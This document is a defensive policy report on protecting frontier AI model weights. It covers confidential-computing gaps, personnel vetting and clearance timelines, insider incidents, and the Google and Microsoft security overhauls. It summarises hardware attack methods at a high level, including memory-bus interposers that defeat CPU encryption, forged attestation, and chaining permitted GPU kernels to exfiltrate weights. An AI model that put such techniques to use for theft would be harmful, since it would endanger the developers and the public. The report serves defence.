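Thiergart and colleagues name three gaps between commercial accelerators and SL5. Blackwell's security depends on a protected CPU, commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, and nothing stops an attacker from combining permitted operations to leak data. Recent research has shown that the first two gaps make each other worse.

An NVIDIA GPU in protected mode works only with a CPU that has Intel's or AMD's version of the technology. The driver inside the CPU's protected virtual machine sets up the encrypted session with the GPU and moves data in and out. Anyone who defeats the CPU's protection can therefore access the data the GPU was supposed to protect, even if the GPU has no flaw.

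In 2025 two groups of researchers defeated the memory encryption in current server CPUs. Their attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, used an interposer, a small device that sits between a server's memory modules and their sockets. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to the way these CPUs encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer who sees enough of the traffic can begin to work out which encrypted text stands for which data.

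TEE.fail used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the keys that Intel's processors use to sign attestation reports. The researchers could then run work on an unprotected GPU and still pass NVIDIA's attestation. A model's owner would have received a valid report and released the decryption key to an unprotected machine.

Intel and AMD do not plan to protect current products against memory bus interposition attacks. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the research does not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD offers no mitigation for the same reason, as it explains in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

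NVIDIA's position is less clear than the SL5 draft suggests. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude only "sophisticated" physical attacks, and they aim to stop interposers on memory from leaking data. But that memory belongs to the CPU, and the white paper leaves its protection to the CPU vendors, who have declined to defend it against interposers. A developer that read only NVIDIA's threat model could believe it had a protection that nobody provides.

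Fixing this requires new silicon because the encryption engine is inside the CPU. *TEE Anchor* notes that an older consumer version of Intel's technology resisted these attacks by varying the encryption with every write, so a remedy is known. But as long as Intel and AMD regard the problem as out of scope, customers can't plan around a date for the fix.

Locked and guarded data centres make the attack harder, since someone has to open the server and install the device. This protects well against ordinary criminals but less well at SL5, where attackers can recruit a technician or intercept a server on its way to the site. Developers that rent machines also rely on another company's guards.

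Some attacks do not require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, from which the chip derives the keys that sign its attestation reports. Milan is an older chip, but NVIDIA lists it among the CPUs suitable for protected H100 systems. Confidential computing still makes attacks much harder, and a developer would be foolish to leave it off. But these results count against relying on it alone to stop a capable state, especially where the attacker may already run the host.

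### Permitted operations that add up to a theft

The remaining gap concerns what the accelerator is allowed to run. Suppose one approved program copies data between parts of the GPU's memory, and another sends finished results back to the host. Both are harmless in normal use, but an intruder on the host who can choose their order and targets can copy the weights into the results area and have them sent out. Checking each program's signature would not detect this.

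Thiergart and colleagues see promise in two approaches. One is a research design by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *Ascend-CC*, from Huawei's research centre in Zurich and ETH Zurich, who changed the firmware of a Huawei Ascend 910A accelerator so that no part of the host needs protection. The steps are as follows:

1. The model and the user's data arrive at the accelerator in encrypted form.
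2. The accelerator removes the host's access to the memory that will hold them.
3. The accelerator compares the full list of tasks, and the programs they use, with what the model's owner approved.
4. It decrypts the model and the data, and runs the tasks.
5. It encrypts the results before it lets the host see that part of memory again.

The accelerator checks the list as a whole, so a hostile host cannot add an extra copying task. The design also removes the CPU from the chain of trust, so an attack on the CPU's memory would yield only encrypted data. It reduced speed by less than 1 percent in the reported tests.

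In those tests, Dhar and colleagues used models of at most 13 billion parameters on an accelerator with 32 gigabytes of memory, while a leading model needs many chips that exchange data constantly. They also left out side-channel attacks, which are among the methods that matter most at SL5. Still, they did not have to change the hardware, and they expect the approach to work on other accelerators, including GPUs.

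At the H100's pace of about three years from patents to cloud rental, a developer that asked for new circuits in December 2026 would get them around the end of 2029, the very end of the period in which the SL5 Task Force wants all of SL5 to be ready. A firmware change could arrive considerably sooner. But secure accelerators run only firmware that their manufacturer has signed, so a developer that buys its chips could not install the change without persuading the supplier to sign it.

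The other approach does not involve the supplier. The programs that run on a GPU are called kernels, and engineers often fuse several of them into one for speed. A developer could allow only fused kernels that its own staff have verified cannot leak data, alone or in combination. An intruder would then have far fewer kernels to recombine. Fewer kernels also mean fewer instructions from the CPU, so the developer might recover some of the speed lost to encryption.

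The developer's own engineers have to repeat the verification whenever researchers change a kernel. That seems manageable for a finished model that answers queries with the same code. It looks much harder for training, or for research into a model's inner workings, where people constantly try new code. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether either approach is practical for these kinds of work. Fused kernels also don't address the CPU or physical attack, so a developer that uses them has to combine them with other controls on the same chips.

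### Tamper resistance

An accelerator has to decrypt model weights to calculate with them. On the H100, the weights also sit unencrypted in the memory beside the processor, inside the same package. NVIDIA considers this memory safe from everyday physical attack tools. A server with eight H100s has up to 640 gigabytes of it, so it can hold much of a large model in readable form.

The SL5 draft requires tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, not only around the circuits that store keys. The hardware should detect attempts to open or probe it, and may respond by erasing the data it holds. Banks already use small devices that work this way to guard their encryption keys. An AI server is much harder to enclose because it draws far more power, needs a steady flow of air or liquid for cooling, and breaks down often enough that technicians have to open it. Erasing a server's memory would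 not destroy the model, since the developer has other copies, but false alarms could repeatedly interrupt a training run across thousands of machines.

Thiergart and colleagues let each company choose mechanisms based on its assessment of its risks. Sensors and seals around a finished server would be a reasonable place to start, because a company can add them without waiting for a tapeout. They would also make it harder to insert an interposer unnoticed. But they can't stop someone from altering the chip during manufacture, so under the draft, chip makers are expected to use anti-tamper methods from design onwards.

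The US government has more experience with such methods than any AI company, but much of it is hard to share. The Institute for Progress notes that the government has withheld some anti-tamper technology because it is sensitive. A technique that protects military electronics becomes less effective once a foreign state can study it, and any state could buy a commercial GPU that used it and take the chip apart. The chip maker's engineers and the staff at its factories, which are often abroad, would also have to learn the technique.

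Private companies face similar barriers to using other government hardware. The Trusted Foundry programme, which approves chip suppliers for sensitive work, is open to them only if they are contracting for the government. The strongest class of encryption devices approved by the National Security Agency is also reserved for the government and its contractors.

The Institute for Progress wants the government to license or release what it can of its secret anti-tamper methods, and to pay for fitting such methods into normal chip design. It also proposes public testbeds where specialists would try to break into AI hardware, both physically and by reading its emissions. The testbeds could help even if the government's methods stay secret, because chip makers would learn which of their own defences fail. They may be the more realistic part of the plan for the next few years, since officials can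 set one up without first agreeing what to declassify, and the findings could still influence chips that have not reached tapeout.

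## Vetting, clearing and hiring people

Shielded rooms and encrypted chips offer little protection against people who are supposed to be inside. Researchers have to run experiments on models and technicians have to repair servers, so any of them could copy, leak or damage what they work with. The US government tries to reduce this insider threat by investigating people before it trusts them with secrets. Most staff at AI developers can't go through the government's system, but its record is the best available evidence of how long serious vetting takes.

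### One person's route to a clearance

Nobody can apply for a US security clearance on their own. Before a defence contractor can sponsor an engineer to work with Top Secret material, it needs a facility clearance, which is the government's approval of the company itself, and a contract that involves classified information.

The engineer gives fingerprints and fills in a long form about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and debts. Errors cause delay. A rejected case takes 12.5 days on average to sort out, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the reform of federal vetting. Only 2.9 percent of cases were rejected between April and June 2026.

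Investigators then check police, court and financial records, and interview the engineer and people who know them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does about 95 percent of the federal government's background investigations, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025). An adjudicator reads the results and decides whether the engineer's foreign ties, debts or past conduct pose too great a risk. Some jobs also require a polygraph, which many staff at the US nuclear weapons laboratories resisted.

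The checks continue after approval. Investigators used to review each person every few years, but DCSA withdrew most of these reviews in June 2026 in favour of continuous vetting, which searches records automatically. In February, DCSA (2026) began enrolling more contractor staff in Rap Back, an FBI service that sends an alert when an enrolled person has a new criminal record entry.

Someone has to follow up the alerts, which rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to over 100,000 by the spring of 2025, according to a GAO director's testimony to Congress (Czyz 2026, *Personnel Vetting*). Contractors complain that an unresolved alert can stop an employee from moving to a new project, and that DCSA gives no reliable date for resolving it.

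### How long a clearance takes

A first Top Secret clearance for contractors' staff takes an average of 243 days: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate. A Secret clearance takes an average of 197 days, including 117 for adjudication. DCSA presented these figures at a recent meeting with contractors, according to the recruitment site ClearanceJobs.

Other official figures are much lower because they cover fewer stages or leave out the slowest cases.

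| What the figure covers | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor staff, all stages, all cases | 243 days | 197 days |
| Whole government, all stages, fastest 90 percent, January to March 2026 | 148 days | 85 days |
| Investigation only, all cases, April to June 2026 | 82 days | 57 days |
| Investigation only, fastest 90 percent, April to June 2026 | 67 days | 49 days |

(The last three rows use the government's broader categories of high-risk and moderate-risk positions, which include Top Secret and Secret clearances respectively.)

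The first row is the most useful to an AI developer, whose staff would probably go through the system as contractors. A team can't open a secure site until all its essential members are cleared, so the slow cases matter more to a planner than the fast ones. Older figures need particular caution because GAO found that 86 percent of the timing data it analysed from 2024 was inaccurate, and that much of what agencies reported from 2020 to 2024 understated the real times. Officials say they have since corrected the main error.

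A Top Secret clearance for a contractor takes eight months on average, two months longer than the SL5 Task Force's target for activating SL5. To meet that target, staff who need a clearance would have to start the process before the company decided to activate SL5.

Agencies can make a preliminary determination from the forms, fingerprints and a few quick checks, which lets a person begin work while the investigation continues. These determinations took an average of 24 days for high-risk positions in the spring of 2026. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* estimates that about 80 percent of workers start this way, although only about half of agencies supplied data. An AI developer could use the same approach to start recruits on less sensitive work, but it would be unwise to let someone handle model weights after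 only a partial check.

Automation could shorten the wait further. A DCSA official said that AI was taking background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, 2026). But even if the investigation took no time, the average Top Secret case for a contractor would still need 146 days for its other two stages, so large savings now depend on adjudication.

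### The backlog since 2014

Waiting times depend heavily on how many cases are already in the queue. In 2015 hackers stole vetting files on more than 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, which ran the investigations at the time. *Backlog of Personnel Security Clearance Adjudications* (2022), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, traced the growth of the backlog to events that this breach set off.

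| Date | Pending investigations |
|---|---|
| August 2014 | About 190,000 |
| April 2018 | 725,000 |
| After DCSA took over in October 2019 | 188,000 |
| September 2024 | 291,200 |
| End of 2025 | About 117,000 |
| April to June 2026 | 121,000 or over 152,000 |

The first figure comes from FAS's *Backlog of Security Clearance Investigations Declines* and the next two from DCSA's *FY20 NDAA HR2500 House Report Response*. The 2024 figure is from DVIDS (2025), the US military's news service, and the 2025 figure is from the Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*. The council's main report and its supplement give different totals for spring 2026, with no explanation, but both show the queue growing again, partly because continuous vetting now generates its own investigations. The government also stopped counting reinvestigations in 2022, so the table is only a rough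 guide to the trend.

Some defence contractors reported waiting 534 days for clearances during the worst period, according to Defense One (2020). The government cut the queue with more staff and some automation, and by letting agencies postpone reinvestigations, so some of the improvement came from checking people less often.

Work on the replacement computer system has gone worse. The Department of Defense began developing the National Background Investigation Services, or NBIS, in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. It missed that date and several later ones, and paused the work in early 2024. NBIS and the old systems it was meant to replace cost $2.4 billion through fiscal year 2024, and the department projects another $2.2 billion through 2031. It now plans to complete the modernisation by September 2027, eight years late, by updating the old systems instead of building entirely new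 ones.

Czyz told Congress that even this date is based on an unreliable schedule. The programme's managers have not identified a critical path, which is the longest chain of dependent tasks and sets a project's earliest finish date. They argued that identifying one would misrepresent and constrain their flexible way of working. GAO replied that without a critical path, managers can't tell which delays will push back the end date. An AI developer that builds its own vetting system could easily repeat this mistake, because software teams tend to work in the same flexible way.

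Most AI staff can't enter the clearance queue, which is a bigger obstacle than the queue itself. If the government agreed to vet 5,000 of them at once, the smaller of the two 2026 totals would rise by only about 4 percent.

### Why AI developers cannot simply join

A clearance exists to protect the government's secrets. A developer with a classified contract can sponsor the people who need classified information for that contract, but it can't sponsor everyone who works near its commercial models, however dangerous those models may be.

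The company would also need a facility clearance, for which DCSA examines foreign ownership, control and influence. Many AI developers have foreign investors, so the clearance may require restrictions on what those investors can see or decide. DCSA aims to complete this vetting within 14 days for 90 percent of applications, and to have any necessary restrictions in place within 45 days on average. Even if DCSA missed these targets by a wide margin, approving the company could be quicker than clearing its staff.

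Citizenship is a bigger difficulty. The government grants clearances only to US citizens, apart from narrow exceptions that allow limited access. Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that an extremely high proportion of technical staff at AI companies are not US citizens, and that some of them may be irreplaceable in critical positions. Drawing on her own contact with the companies, she guessed informally that around 70 percent of the technical staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, might be East Asian. Her guess describes apparent origin, and many engineers of East Asian origin are US citizens, so we can't infer from it how many people at xAI could get a clearance. Public figures on citizenship at AI developers are scarce.

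A company can't solve the problem by hiring only citizens, either. Federal law generally forbids employers from preferring citizens over permanent residents unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. That exception doesn't cover a developer acting on its own initiative.

State law adds limits on what a private employer can find out. The SL5 Standard's list of *Open Questions* names three statutes that may restrict monitoring, two of them in California, where several leading developers are based:

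- California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act regulates background reports on a person's character and reputation. The employer must tell the person about the report and get written permission.
- The California Privacy Rights Act gives employees rights over the personal data their employer holds, including the right to see it.
- Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans, and lets people sue if it fails to get it.

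Vetting is still possible under all of these laws, since a company can make consent a condition of some jobs. But lawyers have to review each check and each monitoring tool, state by state, before the programme starts. This review also takes time, and starting it early costs little.

Thiergart thinks government clearances are too slow for the AI industry, and that the United States should see anyone who wants to work for its side and can pass some new kind of test as an asset. That test would be difficult to design because investigators depend on records and interviews, which are harder to get when an applicant grew up in a country whose government may be trying to recruit them. The *Open Questions* list includes how to make checks on non-citizens and staff at foreign offices equivalent to those on US citizens.

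### The SL5 Standard's private substitute

The SL5 Standard replaces clearances with five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how close a person's job brings them to protected models and critical infrastructure. The standard's *Security Architecture Overview* describes the scheme as the strongest approximation of government clearances feasible for a private company.

| | Lowest level | Highest levels |
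|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Baseline checks | Verified interviews with the person and their references |
| Monitoring | Periodic checks | Close monitoring of how the person uses restricted systems |
| Obligations | Ordinary non-disclosure agreement | Special rules for people who look after the weights, and restrictions after they leave |

Two further rules limit what one trusted person can do. Critical operations on protected models need approval from two people. A Red Zone is any area that may hold or process SL5-protected information, and anyone who enters one without an escort must be at SenL-5 and follow a two-person rule, so that nobody is there alone.

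Every place from which staff can reach the SL5 Network, including research offices, is a Red Zone. A developer that moved its main research onto that network would therefore have to vet most of its researchers to the highest level or escort them all day. The two-person rule also requires a lot of staff. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each, so a post that always needs two people requires more than eight, before allowing for holidays and illness.

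Some of the obligations may be hard to enforce. California law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so restrictions after employment would have to focus on secrecy. The vetting files would be another risk. A foreign intelligence service that stole them would learn which employees have debts, relatives abroad or personal problems, much as with the files stolen in 2015. A developer would have to protect them almost as carefully as the weights.

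The scheme's main weakness is that a company can't search intelligence files for an applicant's contacts with a foreign service. It can verify the applicant's account of their life, but a recruit sent by a capable state would have a story designed to survive ordinary checks. The *Security Architecture Overview* accepts that developers may need government involvement, through classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information or new legal powers. The *Open Questions* list includes the question of whether private vetting is sufficient.

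New legal powers could resemble those used in the nuclear power industry. Private companies own most US nuclear plants, and their workers do not need a clearance just to enter. The Atomic Energy Act requires operators to fingerprint everyone with unescorted access and obtain an FBI criminal history check on them. Federal regulations add checks on identity, employment, credit and character, a psychological assessment, drug and alcohol testing, and continued observation of workers' behaviour. They also require operators to share information, so that someone turned away by one plant can't simply apply to another.

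A similar law for AI developers would remove much of the legal doubt about what they may check, and it would not have to exclude non-citizens. It would still fall short of what SL5 seems to require, because criminal and credit records are unlikely to expose a foreign agent. Congress would have to pass the law and a regulator write the rules before any company could use them. Of the three forms of government help, sharing information about specific threats to specific people could probably begin soonest.

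### Finding the security engineers

These protections need people to design and run them, and few people have defended a network against a state's best hackers. Most of the best-resourced attacks never become public, so experience of them is concentrated in intelligence agencies, the armed forces and a few large technology companies.

AI developers publish little about how many such people they employ or how long it takes to find them, so the closest recent evidence comes from government. DiMolfetta reported in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (2026) that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US civilian networks, had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September 2026. The agency was rebuilding its workforce after cuts the year before. So even an employer that can sponsor its own recruits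 for clearance may have to wait for them.

The clearance delay partly helps a private developer, which can offer a job that needs no clearance and have the engineer at work within weeks while CISA's recruits wait. But the developer would be competing for the same people as the agencies whose help it needs at SL5, so hiring too many of them could weaken those agencies.

A developer that obtains classified work should look first for people who already hold clearances. Within the Department of Defense, it takes about two days to accept an already vetted person who moves to a new organisation at the same or a lower level, compared with months for a newcomer. People with clearances can also start building the vetting programme. They should be among the first security hires, because they will need time to learn how AI research works before they can write rules that researchers will follow.

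### Secrets that people can carry in their heads

On or about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Federal authorities arrested one of the company's engineers, a 35-year-old Saudi national, on 9 October. According to the complaint, summarised in the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI determined that the device had been there for about two days. Cameras had recorded the engineer near the room on several earlier dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there, which often covered unpublished research and business plans.

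The engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, as 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*. On 24 November a judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. His lawyer said in a motion that prosecutors had conceded that they had no new evidence that he stole trade secrets, and none that he acted as a Saudi agent, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026), which cited CNBC. Prosecutors objected that the defence had no basis for treating their investigation as finished.

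OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). But a hidden recorder can capture conversations without that access, and encrypted chips and caps on network traffic don't prevent it. Nobody knows yet whether deeper vetting would have helped. A search of the room found the device and camera footage gave investigators a lead, and both measures can be put in place quickly.

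*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND (July 2026), covers this kind of secret. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design knowledge that makes AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who stole 16 months' worth of insights could match a model's performance with a quarter of the computing power otherwise needed.

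Unlike weights, insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and some fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. A network cap that delays the theft of weights by a year would hardly slow the theft of insights. At 500 kilobits per second, a five-kilobyte description of a new training method would take less than a tenth of a second to send.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal insights and defined five insight security levels against the same five classes of attacker that RAND uses for weights. Participants in their study rated human methods, such as recruiting or befriending staff, as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. Employees may also give away a secret without noticing, at a conference or over dinner, with no attacker involved.

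Their central remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing people, information and systems so that few employees know a complete secret. Up to the third level, developers can do this while still operating much like an ordinary company, by classifying documents, separating parts of the network and running an insider-threat programme. The fourth and fifth levels may require vetting to government standards and restrictions on researchers' travel and communications. Developers might be unable to take some of these measures without government help.

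Thiergart thinks the extreme compartmentalisation used in secret government programmes would slow AI research too much. The RAND researchers agree that protecting insights conflicts with productivity more than protecting weights does, but they leave each developer to decide which insights justify the lost productivity. A company could, for example, protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights only at the second. That seems a sensible starting point if a stolen model would be immediately dangerous, but it is much less sensible if the main fear is a rival state that has plenty of chips and lacks only the methods.

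Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count personnel security programmes among the long-lead items, and advise developers that may one day need the higher levels to plan for them now. Starting early also helps protect insights. A company can cut off access to a file immediately, but it can't make several hundred employees forget what they have already heard, so new compartments protect only the ideas that come later.

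## How Google and Microsoft rebuilt their systems after state intrusions

Any new protection has to be added while the company is operating, and its staff depend on tools and connections that nobody has fully listed. Google and Microsoft each rebuilt how people and machines access internal systems after intrusions tied to foreign states. Both had money, strong engineers and their leaders' support, but the work still took years. Nearly all of it was on software and access rules, which make up most of what RAND asks for up to SL3. Even security work that needs no new buildings or chips can therefore have a long lead time.

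### Operation Aurora and the trusted office network

In 2009 hackers broke into Google and more than two dozen other companies in a campaign known as Operation Aurora. Google disclosed the intrusion in January 2010 and attributed it to China. The intruders stole intellectual property and got into particular Gmail accounts. They were especially interested in login systems, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a public-private panel that investigated major incidents for the US government. They wanted to know where companies kept the source code for account logins, which engineers wrote it, and how the companies managed the cryptographic keys behind those logins.

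Like most companies, Google trusted its office network. A computer in the office could reach internal services directly, and staff elsewhere joined the network through a VPN, an encrypted connection from outside. Anyone who took over a laptop on that network could try every service the laptop could reach. By 2011 Google saw this as a problem, according to Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams (2019), in *How Google adopted BeyondCorp*. Google replaced this system with BeyondCorp, which checks the user and the device at every request, regardless of network, and encrypts the traffic.

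Security was only one motive for BeyondCorp. Tishbi and colleagues also mention staff who worked from cafés and on phones, and contractors who needed only a few internal services. BeyondCorp made remote work easier, which probably helped it keep support inside the company. An AI developer that moves its researchers onto an isolated network can't offer them a similar benefit.

Google's overhaul after Aurora also included sign-in with hardware security keys, small devices that a user plugs in or taps. A key works only on the real website, so an attacker who tricks someone into typing a password on a fake page still can't log in. The Cyber Safety Review Board doesn't say when Google rolled out the keys or measure their effect. Microsoft has published figures for a similar change, which are a better guide to how long it takes.

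### Google's migration in order

Google audited its entire fleet of devices before introducing BeyondCorp (Google, 2019). BeyondCorp grants access according to the state of a device, so it needs an accurate record of each one, and this was difficult to compile. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes an inventory that drew on more than 15 sources, many of which identified the same laptop differently. One listed its serial number, another the serial number of its hard drive, and a third the address of its network card. Technicians also swapped parts between machines during repairs, and people made typing errors. Sometimes one record described two computers, and somebody had to inspect both to separate them.

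Mismatches in a tiny fraction of the inventory's records could lock hundreds or thousands of employees out of their applications. Google therefore began with a rough inventory built from a handful of sources and a policy that copied its old access rules. It applied this policy only to devices outside the trusted network and tightened the rules as the records improved.

The next layer was the office network. Google installed a certificate, a kind of digital identity card, on each device and made the network check it before connecting the device. Engineers first ran the new policy server in an audit mode that only compared its decisions with the existing ones, and began enforcing its decisions when few differences remained. *Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) reports that this layer took years to deploy fully. Several more years passed before the network could use the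 inventory's ratings of how far to trust each device.

Meanwhile, engineers looked for programs that would stop working under the new rules. They sampled traffic passing through the company's routers, then put a simulator on employees' computers that logged every connection the new network would have blocked. The logs showed who would have trouble and which services were responsible. They also revealed services that Google had supposedly shut down but that were still running for no clear purpose. Some common tools, such as shared network folders, lacked adequate encryption, and Google had to start a separate project to replace them.

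The migration sped up once Google had an access proxy, a gateway that checks each request before passing it to an internal web application. Most of Google's heavily used applications already ran in a browser, so their teams could use instructions and ready-made tools to move them behind the proxy. An automated process then began moving computers to the new network if their logs showed no conflicts, and it moved more than half the fleet within a year.

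That year doesn't include the groundwork, though it is the figure in Google's papers that planners would be most tempted to borrow. Google already had the certificates, network controls and traffic logs, and it had preferred browser applications since before the project began. A company that relies on programs that connect directly to its servers would have more to rewrite before it could move anyone.

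Google moved people in groups, starting with a small pilot near the project team, then offices with trained local technicians, and leaving critical business work until it had a record of success. At first, Google moved a computer only after judging from its logs that the user would probably have no trouble. Later, it moved whole sites by default, except for people whose jobs depended on incompatible programs. Anyone facing an urgent deadline could postpone the move.

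Peck and colleagues reported that BeyondCorp's share of requests to technical support fell from 0.8 to 0.3 percent during the rollout. This is good evidence that the migration didn't disrupt work much. It doesn't show how many intrusions BeyondCorp prevented, which would be hard to measure even from inside the company.

### The exceptions that stayed

Some applications could not use the proxy. Engineers' design software relied on shared folders, and other programs needed direct connections to servers that checked their licences. Google built encrypted tunnels for many of these. It opened temporary gaps in the new network's rules for some essential services, but only if the services' owners had a concrete plan to close the gaps. According to Osborn and colleagues, each exception had a named owner and an expiry date that software enforced.

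Even so, many exceptions lasted far longer than Google expected. After the first large migration succeeded, managers lost interest, and Google switched off the analysis that had shown which programs still needed the old network. The groups with exceptions ranged from dozens to thousands of people, and some handled financial operations or physical security. No single executive was in charge of all these groups. Full-time employees could also grant themselves an exception by choosing a task from a list of those known to be incompatible.

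In 2019, eight years after Google had recognised the problem, Tishbi and colleagues wrote that the company was still improving BeyondCorp. The pandemic eventually forced many teams off the old network, which existed only in the offices. In 2020 and 2021 they moved their remaining work to the VPN, which BeyondCorp was supposed to make unnecessary. Google accepted this as an intermediate step because the VPN at least gave each permitted connection a known owner.

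A planner who measures lead time up to when a protection works in daily use has to decide which users to count. Most of Google's staff were on the new network years before the last groups joined, and an intruder would look for the groups that had not yet moved.

### Storm-0558 and the key from 2016

Google's threat researchers have linked at least one entity in the group behind Aurora to Storm-0558, which the Cyber Safety Review Board considers affiliated with the Chinese government. In May and June 2023, Storm-0558 read email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, all Microsoft customers. The victims included the US Secretary of Commerce and the US ambassador to China. Storm-0558 downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

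The intruders used a stolen signing key. When a user logs in to a cloud service, the identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. Other services accept any token with a valid signature, so whoever has the key can create a token in anyone's name. Microsoft had created the stolen key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021.

The key was still valid in 2023, two years after it was due to be replaced. Microsoft had designed its consumer identity system more than 20 years earlier, and staff replaced its keys by hand. After this manual work contributed to a major outage in 2021, Microsoft paused all key replacement in that system to keep the service stable. It had already automated the job in its newer system for businesses and intended to do the same for consumers, but had not yet done so. It also had no alarm to warn staff how old the active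 keys were.

At customers' request, Microsoft listed the valid keys for its consumer and enterprise systems at one common address, but it did not adequately update the software that checks tokens. Some applications, including email, then accepted either kind of key, so a consumer key could give access to government mailboxes when it should not have.

The State Department detected the theft before Microsoft did. On 15 June 2023 it noticed unusual access to its mail, and the next day an alert its analysts had written went off. The alert used a log available only to customers with a premium licence. Microsoft acted quickly once it understood the problem. By 3 July, 17 days after the State Department's warning, it had revoked the key, fixed the email flaw and replaced its other signing keys.

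Finding out how the thieves got the key was much harder. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses and still had no answer when the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its work in March 2024. The company had published a probable explanation in September 2023. It soon realised that it had no evidence for a central part of that explanation, but didn't correct the post for six months. This matters for judging Microsoft's later progress reports, because outsiders have to rely on the company's account of its repairs.

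### What the Review Board found

The Board's report, published in April 2024, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Other large cloud companies had responded to the 2009 Aurora campaign by adding controls that Microsoft lacked, while Microsoft had left an old system largely unchanged. Google had rebuilt its login systems so that, as far as possible, each token it issued had a database entry, which a forged token would lack. It also replaced keys automatically where it could.

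The Cyber Safety Review Board listed eight technical measures that would each have helped to prevent, limit or reveal the intrusion. The comparison between Google and Microsoft is limited because nobody can say which measure mattered most, or whether Google's design would have stopped a group that had chosen Google as its target.

An earlier intrusion may also have led to the theft of the key. In 2021, Storm-0558 got into Microsoft's corporate network through the laptop of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought the year before. Microsoft believes the group had compromised the laptop before the purchase and that this intrusion was probably connected to the stolen key, but it has no direct evidence of the connection.

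In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed a separate intrusion by Midnight Blizzard, which the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group had read sensitive corporate email, and Microsoft added in March that the group had also reached source code and internal systems. According to TechTarget's *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism*, the group got in through an old test account that lacked multi-factor authentication. Microsoft had announced its reform programme only two months before the disclosure, so the intrusion is weak evidence about whether the programme worked, though it does show how much an attacker can gain from one forgotten account.

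### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced the programme, called the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. In May 2024 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, made security the company's first priority. Microsoft's *September 2024 progress report* (2024) said the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on the initiative, in a company with more than 100,000 engineers, product managers and designers. Senior leaders reviewed progress every week, and their pay depended partly on it.

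In the same report, Microsoft marked only two of the Review Board's recommendations as complete, both about what leaders should plan and prioritise. The technical recommendations, such as those on logging and token handling, were still in progress. Executives can reorder priorities within weeks, but engineers then have to change the systems one by one.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put the effort by April 2025 at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working for 11 months, which is about 31,000 years of work. The November edition, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), raised the number of engineers to 35,000. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) counted five of the programme's 28 objectives as nearly complete, the same number as in April. In Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three objectives had reached their target, three were close, and twelve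 had made significant progress. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) gives more figures for July.

| | September 2024 | April 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, as full-time engineers | 34,000 | 34,000 | 35,000 | – |
| Objectives complete or nearly so | – | 5 of 28 | 5 of 28 | 6 |
| Sign-in that resists phishing | All production systems, some office systems | 92 percent of staff accounts | 99.6 percent of staff and devices | 99.97 percent of user and device pairs |
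| Tokens checked by one standard program | 73 percent | 90 percent | 94 percent | – |
| Protection of signing keys | Keys in secure hardware, replaced automatically | Consumer signing service on protected machines, business service moving | About 95 percent of business signing machines moved | – |
| Credentials confined to one environment | – | About 94 percent | About 98 percent | 98.7 percent |
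| Unused applications removed | 730,000 | – | 83,000 more | 1.4 million |

(A dash means that Microsoft's summary for that date has no comparable figure.)

Microsoft put its signing keys in secure hardware within ten months of launching the programme. Phishing-resistant sign-in, which many companies would expect to be quick and easy, covered 92 percent of staff accounts after 17 months. Even a small remaining gap can matter, because Midnight Blizzard needed only one account. In a company with 500,000 user-device pairs, 99.97 percent coverage would leave 150 unprotected.

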